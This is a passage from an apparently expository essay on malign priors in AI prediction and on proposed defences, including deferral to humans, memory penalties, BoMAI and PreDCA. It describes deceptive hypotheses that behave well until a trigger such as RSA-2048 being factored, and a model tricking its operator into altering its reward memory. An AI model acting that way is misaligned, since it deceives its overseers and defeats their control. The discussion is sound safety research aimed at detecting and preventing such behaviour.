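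Several commenters thought the Oracle had no basis for guessing what simulators want, since for every civilisation with one aim there might be another with the opposite aim. Matolcsi replied that a slight imbalance between opposing aims is enough, and that all simulators would share at least one interest, in having the humans hand power to a machine that estimates simulators' values and serves them. This reply allows for some influence in principle, but it gives no reason to expect the Oracle to find the imbalance.

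Expected value is a good answer when the people deciding already know what they value, but it is much less useful for software that is trying to learn a person's goals. A commenter on Christiano's original argument describes how simulators could attack the learning itself, using the hypothesis that the figure the software observes only looks human and really has the simulators' goals. This hypothesis predicts the same approvals and refusals from the user as an honest one, so the software can't tell them apart from the record. It can't choose between them by comparing stakes either, because that requires the utility function it is trying to infer.

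Calculating expected value also requires a prior over worlds. Weighting worlds by their stakes reduces the influence of simulations that take little compute to run, but it does not determine which worlds should get more prior probability.

### A malign prior that nobody can use

*Malign Prior Arguments* lists a post in which Steiner accepts the argument but denies that it matters much. He at first suspected that the argument was wrong, because the simple worlds that might interfere seemed far outnumbered by the complicated worlds they would have to influence. He changed his mind after making rough estimates of the program lengths.

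An honest program must describe our universe, which might take a few hundred bits, and the type of computer that receives the data, which might take a few thousand. It must then specify one computer among all the similar ones in the universe. If quantum physics produces many branches of history, this last part could be by far the longest. Steiner notes that the clicks of a Geiger counter, each of which could have gone another way, add up to 100 million bits in only a few years.

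The simulators need a world about as complex as ours, but they only have to pick out the computer from those whose owners use M, so the number of bits they save depends on how many people use M. Suppose an honest program needs 1,000 bits to select one computer. If only one owner in our universe ever uses M, the simulators save nearly all of those bits and probably control the answer. If every owner uses M, they save almost nothing, and the honest program determines the answer. An exception is a user who stands out, such as the first person to use M for a decision that affects the whole universe, because that person is easy to describe however many others follow.

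A commenter doubted that a world with so much computing power could have a short program. Steiner replied that a short program can run every other program by alternating among them, so a short description is compatible with unlimited computation. The simulators might still have to wait an extremely long time for a useful result, and the instruction to read it would then have to specify a very late moment.

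Nobody has a device that computes M, and the approximations that people use ignore anything they can't simulate. According to a comment below Xu's post, if every atom in the universe tested one program in the shortest physically meaningful time, and kept going until the universe ran down, they would test about 10^250 programs. That would cover all programs of up to about 830 bits, but none of them would have time to run properly.

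Steiner and Kosoy disagree most about how much abstract reasoning can reveal about what simulators want. Steiner thinks this would be very hard to work out without running the simulators' world, because a world with simple laws can have inhabitants with complicated desires, as ours does. He allows for a few easy cases, such as guessing that most simulators would avoid giving an answer that would set off a bomb and destroy the universe. Kosoy expects a sufficiently intelligent system to learn much more than this from general patterns among civilisations. There is no evidence yet about how much such reasoning can reveal, but Steiner's view is stronger for any system that people can build or test now.

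Steiner also doubts that we can learn much from the argument about neural networks that develop their own goals. A network might learn to plan because planning helps it solve its training problems. Simulators plan only because somebody ran a world long enough to produce life, so their influence on M depends on more computation than any training process will ever supply.

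## Proposed defences against malign hypotheses

Data from before the trigger can't distinguish a malign hypothesis from an honest one, so a defence has to use some other difference between them. The two make different predictions when the trigger arrives, and software that compares them can refer the decision to a person before it acts. The malign hypothesis may also need more computing power, or describe a world with inhabitants that the honest one doesn't include.

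### Acting only on agreement

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes software that learns to act like a person, called the demonstrator, and hands decisions back to that person when its leading hypotheses make different predictions. In the running example, the demonstrator is the user, and the software takes four steps each day.

1. It ranks the policies in its mixture by their current weights, using only the user's own decisions as evidence.
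2. It goes down the ranking and shortlists each policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those above it. The designers choose α, which is a very small number.
3. For each possible answer, it finds the lowest probability that any shortlisted policy gives.
4. It gives each answer with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the user to decide.

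Suppose a request is under the limit and the shortlist has two policies, one that slips on one day in twenty and another on one day in ten. The lowest probabilities are 90% for approval and 5% for refusal, so the software asks 5% of the time. Now suppose the shortlist contains H and the switching rule, and a request over the limit arrives on day 1,000. Each answer has a lowest probability of zero, so the software is certain to ask, and the user's refusal eliminates the switching rule. This works even if the switching rule has a million times H's weight, as long as H is still on the shortlist.

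As long as the user's true policy is on the shortlist, the software is never more likely to give a particular answer on its own than the user would be. If it asks the user with probability q, the total probability of any answer is at most (1 + q) times its probability if the user decided alone.

The true policy is unlikely to drop off the shortlist if α is small enough. When answers come from a policy, the expected value of 1/(that policy's weight) never rises. For the 40-bit policy with random slips, 1/weight starts at 2^40. The chance that it ever reaches 2^50 is at most 2^40/2^50, or about one in 1,000, so with α = 2^(-50) the policy has at least a 99.9% chance of staying on the shortlist forever.

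Cohen and colleagues also prove that the software asks less and less often:

sum over all days of E[q³] ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible answers and w is the true policy's prior weight. Their main theorem states that events that would be very unlikely with the user in charge remain unlikely with the software in charge, apart from the small chance that the true policy drops off the shortlist. It assumes that the world doesn't react to who made a decision.

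These guarantees are weak for realistic numbers. With two answers, w = 2^(-40) and α = 2^(-50), the bound on the sum is about 8 × 10^58, which would allow the software to ask every day for longer than the universe has existed. Over 10,000 days, the main theorem is useful only for events to which the user gives a probability below about 2^(-3 × 10^22). The bound on asking grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, because α has to be smaller than w, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

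In a small test, the software did far better than its guarantee. It had about half a million candidate policies for a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. No client left in any of the 20 runs, and the software asked an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, although most steps contained no request.

The method also assumes that the user's policy is in the mixture. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the result, argues that this assumption is easier to satisfy when imitating a person than when predicting a whole world, because the software can be bigger than the person it models.

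### How often the software has to ask

In the comments on that post, Paul Christiano gives a case in which the software has to ask about as many questions as it has hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and 1,000 decisions, one a day, that could each cause a catastrophe. On 999 days, one false hypothesis disagrees with all the others, which are right. On the remaining day, the false hypotheses all recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. Nobody knows in advance which day that is, so the software has to ask every day, because the hypothesis that disagrees might be the true one.

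Following the majority would lead to only one error here, which is consistent with M's limit of 30 errors for a 30-bit rule. But avoiding even one error can take a number of questions proportional to 1/w instead of log(1/w), which for H could be a billion. Christiano thinks the weight of a complete description of a person is probably below 2^(-10^14).

Michael Cohen accepts the example but thinks it unrealistic. Most false hypotheses would make different predictions early on, and a question that splits the remaining weight evenly eliminates half of it. The slow phase begins only when the surviving hypotheses all predict well and would each err at a different time. By then, the number of questions depends on the ratio of malign to honest weight, which should be far less than 2^(10^14).

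Christiano replied that even this ratio could be huge. If good models of a person are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the shortest malign model to be 100 bits shorter than the honest one, which could mean 2^100 questions. Cohen objected that a single malign hypothesis takes only one question to eliminate, however much weight it has. But a program 100 bits shorter has room for 100 arbitrary extra bits, so Christiano expects about 2^100 malign variants no longer than the honest program.

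These variants cause many questions only if they err at different times. Cohen argues that simulators have little reason to spread out their attacks. Using up the user's patience would help other simulators, which probably have different goals, and the best moments for an attack will attract many simulators at once. Christiano answers that competent simulators would avoid moments when they were almost certain to be caught. Cohen's argument is stronger for triggers that many malign hypotheses might share, such as the first request for a million pounds, but it depends on guesses about simulators' motives.

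A commenter raised the opposite possibility, that malign hypotheses might all copy the true policy until it drops off the shortlist and then err together. A small enough α makes this unlikely, by the same calculation that gave 99.9%.

### Limiting the malign weight

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs fewer questions if malign hypotheses have little weight. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign hypotheses together weigh at most ε. The software starts by discarding every hypothesis lighter than δ. Kosoy also assumes that asking is always safe, and that predictions from any part of the prior without malign hypotheses would be safe.

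For each request, the software adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict approval and, separately, of those that predict refusal. It acts without asking if the totals differ by more than ε or if all the surviving hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks. The table shows what it does when ε is 0.01.

| Weight for approval | Weight for refusal | Software's action |
|---|---|---|
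| 0.300 | 0.200 | Approves |
| 0.205 | 0.200 | Asks |
| 0.006 | 0.003 | Asks |
| 0.006 | 0 | Approves |

In the first row, removing all the malign weight would still leave approval with at least 0.29, so malign hypotheses can't have changed the result. In the third row, they could account for the whole difference.

At first, each question removes about half of the surviving weight. Once the total is close to ε, a question may remove only one hypothesis, but each remaining hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most about ε/δ are left. The number of questions is therefore at most of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

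Suppose the user follows H, so that δ is 2^(-30). If ε is 2^(-27), the surviving weight is at most 2^(-26) after 27 questions. At most 16 hypotheses then remain, and 15 more questions are enough to find the true one, for a total of 42. If ε is 0.01, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 19 million questions.

The method fails if malign hypotheses hold most of the weight. Suppose they hold 90% and the designers, knowing this, set ε to 0.9. Once the software's questions have eliminated a tenth of the weight, it can no longer act on a majority and has to ask whenever even one hypothesis disagrees. If the designers wrongly set ε to 0.01, the malign hypotheses can form a majority for a false prediction, and the software acts on it. In the earlier comparison of a 450-bit program for simulators with a 1,300-bit honest one, ε/δ is at least 2^850.

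Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settles how many questions the system must ask a person who acts deterministically. For a person who sometimes acts at random, he expected the number to be of order (ε/δ)², and he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. He also worried that many systems built this way might all stop to ask questions at the same time.

### Deferral in neural networks

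Both methods compare many hypotheses, but training a neural network usually produces only one. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who studies how trained systems acquire goals, objected in the same thread that training several networks may not help, because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike and could all make the same false prediction.

Kosoy suggested training one network to recognise when the evidence is ambiguous. It would practise in artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior with limited computing time, receiving a positive reward for a good prediction, a negative reward for a bad one and zero reward for asking. If it made no serious error in n such environments, its chance of failing in another would be of order 1/n.

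Hubinger replied that a network with access to real information could tell training from deployment. For example, it could err only after somebody factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge, since its trainers can't fake that. Kosoy's network would train only on artificial data, and Kosoy assumes that the real world is drawn from the same prior as that data, so the network would have no difference to detect. This answers the objection, but the assumption is very strong. Hubinger also doubts that a network trained this way could compete with one trained on real data.

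### What a time penalty removes

A speed prior lowers the weight of simulated worlds, but in the earlier example it only about doubles the time they need to catch up. Without it, a 450-bit program for simulators needed 2,500 days to catch up with a 200-bit policy that loses 0.1 bits a day. If the simulators' program takes 2^300 steps and the policy takes 2^40, adding the logarithm of each running time to the program's length increases the gap from 250 bits to 510. The simulators then need 5,100 days, or about 14 years instead of seven.

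A speed prior has almost no effect on the switching rule. If H takes 16 steps for each answer and checking the date takes one more, the added penalty is log2(17/16), or about 0.09 bits.

Christiano left open whether selecting only for speed would exclude malign programs altogether. A program that predicts well in order to gain influence has to work out whether to keep cooperating. A faster program could predict well without that reasoning. One can make the question precise with circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates.

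Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that minimal circuits can still be malign. Suppose a circuit has to predict any one of a million users from 100 of that user's answers. Storing a separate rule for each user would take a lot of gates, so the smallest circuit probably contains a general learning method that finds a rule and then runs it. That method has to take little computation to run, but the rules it finds need not. If it selects for short rules, it might find a malign one for some user, which the minimal circuit would then run.

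One commenter asked why the fastest program would learn a rule when it could have the right one built in. Hubinger replied that a stored table grows with every new task, while a learning method can stay the same size. This is plausible for large collections of tasks, though a circuit could also combine stored shortcuts in ways that need little learning.

Another commenter pointed out that the formal proof uses nothing specific to learning or deception. It shows that if a minimal circuit behaves badly on one task in a collection, we can combine the tasks into one whose minimal circuit behaves badly. The important claim, that such a collection exists, depends on the informal argument. Hubinger concludes that a time penalty might be part of a solution but can't be enough on its own.

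### Penalising memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, penalise memory instead of time. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room, where an operator reads its answers and rewards them. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI chooses answers only to maximise the current episode's reward, so any power it gained outside the room would come too late to affect that reward.

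BoMAI could still adopt a false hypothesis about where its reward comes from. On one hypothesis, the reward is the number the operator enters. On another, it is the number the computer's memory eventually holds, which somebody could change after the door opens. The two make the same predictions if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, but the second gives BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into having the memory changed.

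To favour the first hypothesis, Cohen and colleagues allow every hypothesis unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during an episode. They multiply each hypothesis's prior weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. The first hypothesis can work out what happens outside after the episode ends. The second must do so before giving the reward, which should take more cells. If β is 1/1,024, each extra cell adds a 10-bit penalty. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) notes that its safety result requires a limit on memory, not on time.

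Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI's leading hypothesis is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1, assuming that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. As a first test of this assumption, they examined agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks. They found that memory use rose with the size of the environment, but this is weak evidence for an assumption about every possible program.

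A strong penalty also makes the true hypothesis harder to learn. If that hypothesis needs 1,000 cells during an episode and β is 1/1,024, it starts with a penalty of 10,000 bits. A program could also run simulators between episodes, when memory is unlimited, and carry only their short instructions into the next episode.

In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano objected that a guarantee about the distant future is too easy to obtain. A false hypothesis loses weight whenever its predictions differ from the truth, so under almost any prior it can mislead the agent only finitely many times, but even once may be enough to do serious harm. He was discussing an earlier version with a different prior, but the new theorem doesn't specify when the safe period begins either. Cohen replied that the design is meant to exclude dangerous hypotheses without first trying their recommendations,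 and that a human could choose the actions in the early episodes. Christiano also pointed out that BoMAI learns to give answers that look good to the operator, which may not be good.

### Looking for suspicious agents

Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) protocol searches each hypothesis for simulators and discards the hypothesis if it finds any. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, describes a precursor as an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. Examples include the person who switched the AI on and a cat that could have chewed through the power cable.

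1. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI works out which programs are running and which of them are agents, using Kosoy's measure of how well simple goals explain behaviour.
2. It considers what would have happened if each agent had acted differently. If the AI would then never have run, that agent is a precursor.
3. It sorts the precursors. If one of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the whole hypothesis.
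4. It identifies the user as the precursor with the closest causal connection to it. A person at the screen sees almost everything the AI displays and can respond within moments, while someone in another city can't.
5. It infers the user's utility function from what the user did before the AI existed, and acts on it.

Suppose one hypothesis contains only the office and its planet, while another also contains a civilisation that simulates the office. The simulators could have chosen not to run the simulation, so they are precursors in the second hypothesis. Step 3 therefore removes that hypothesis, however much prior weight it has. The switching rule contains no suspicious agent, so step 3 would not remove it.

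PreDCA also has no reward signal for the AI to tamper with. Changing the user's preferences wouldn't help the AI either, since only the user's earlier actions count as evidence.

Step 3 depends on a reliable way to classify agents. Soto points out that distant aliens in our own universe also count as precursors, because they could have invaded long ago, so the AI must not reject every hypothesis that includes aliens. Kosoy proposed combining a rough model of human thinking with measures of intelligence and computing power, but had no concrete plan for building the classifier.

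Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubts that this would be enough. The AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the right one, and simulators could resemble humans closely enough to pass the classifier. On this view, PreDCA moves the problem of finding malign programs into the search for hypotheses without making it much easier.

Soto also questions the test that determines which programs are running. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a set of axioms is consistent and another searches for a contradiction. The result of one can reveal the result of the other, so the test may count both as running when only one is. Kosoy replies that a simulated human produces many intermediate results, so a program that gives the same final answer without them would not count as a human.

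Kosoy answered the main objection by arguing that a general defence may be possible despite the wide variety of attacks, since cryptographers design protocols that resist every attack within their assumptions. Kosoy also no longer thought the classifier necessary, because of a conjecture that the AI and the user should reach similar beliefs if they live in the same world, can observe the same things and start with similar priors. Any simulation that the AI found convincing would then have to contain the user, and the user would have reason to believe in it too.

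Soto asked whether simulators could make tiny changes that gave them a closer connection to the AI than the user has. Kosoy replied that any accurate simulation must reproduce the interaction between the AI and the user, so the user would still meet the required standard. The AI would discard any hypothesis in which no agent, or more than one, met that standard. Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation so rough that the simulated user no longer counts as an agent. The agreement result is a promising way to avoid judging aliens one by one, but it is still a conjecture, and Kosoy isn't sure which assumptions it needs.

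### Putting the predictor inside the world

PreDCA relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of hypotheses for a predictor that is part of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave some probabilities open, and an agent judges a plan by the worst case the hypothesis permits. In the physicalist version, each hypothesis describes both the physical world and the results of computations. If a robot turns left when program P outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, P is running in that world. The AI can find itself by looking for such effects of its own program.

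Under physicalism, simulators should no longer gain weight from a shorter bridge rule. In the earlier example, the honest program was 850 bits longer than the simulators' because its pointer took 1,000 bits and their channel took only 100. Without these, the honest program would be 50 bits shorter. Simulators could still get more weight if their laws were more than 50 bits simpler than ours.

Kosoy has also suggested a smaller change to the Solomonoff prior, which is to draw the physics from a prior that favours short programs and the bridge rule from one that favours easy computations. The bridge rule would be a randomly wired machine with many states, so a complicated rule would be penalised only slightly more than a simple one. Simulators would then gain little from a channel that is easy to describe.

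Christiano worried that a program could run every possible computation and leave the bridge rule to select the useful one without a complexity penalty. Kosoy answered that a randomly wired machine is very unlikely to contain a particular selection rule. For a rule that needs 100 states inside a machine with a million states, the probability is about (1/1,000,000)^100, a penalty of nearly 2,000 bits. Under a prior on short programs, the penalty for the same rule would be only about 100 bits.

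### Learning a better prior

Christiano is wary of trying to write down the right prior in advance, because simulators could exploit whatever its designers overlooked. Kosoy thinks most flaws would do little harm, because simulators from worlds that a flawed prior favours would tend to target other worlds that it favours. The flaw would then raise the weight of both the simulators' worlds and the worlds they target.

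Christiano prefers what he calls epistemic competitiveness, meaning that the software should be able to identify any improvement to its prior that simulators could. For example, simulators gain an advantage by ignoring unimportant decisions. Software could cancel that advantage by giving more weight to hypotheses in which its decision matters. It could apply the same approach to other flaws as it found them, but Christiano concedes that it isn't clear how to build such software.

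He has also proposed learning a prior from people's judgements. A search would look for a text, z, that sets out background beliefs and scores highly on

log2 P(z) + log2 P(data given z)

where people estimate both probabilities. A model would then learn to predict how people would answer new questions if they accepted z. For the user, z might explain that the office has a spending limit and that staff usually follow it. People would give a low probability to a text that added, without any reason, that the user will approve everything from day 1,000.

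One proposed defence would replace program length with people's sense of what is plausible, so a short program for a simulated civilisation would get no special advantage. But the beliefs needed to predict anything complicated could fill far more text than a person could read, so people would need help from AI systems to judge them. The search for these beliefs might also find a text that is persuasive but false, and the model that learns from people's answers could itself be malign.
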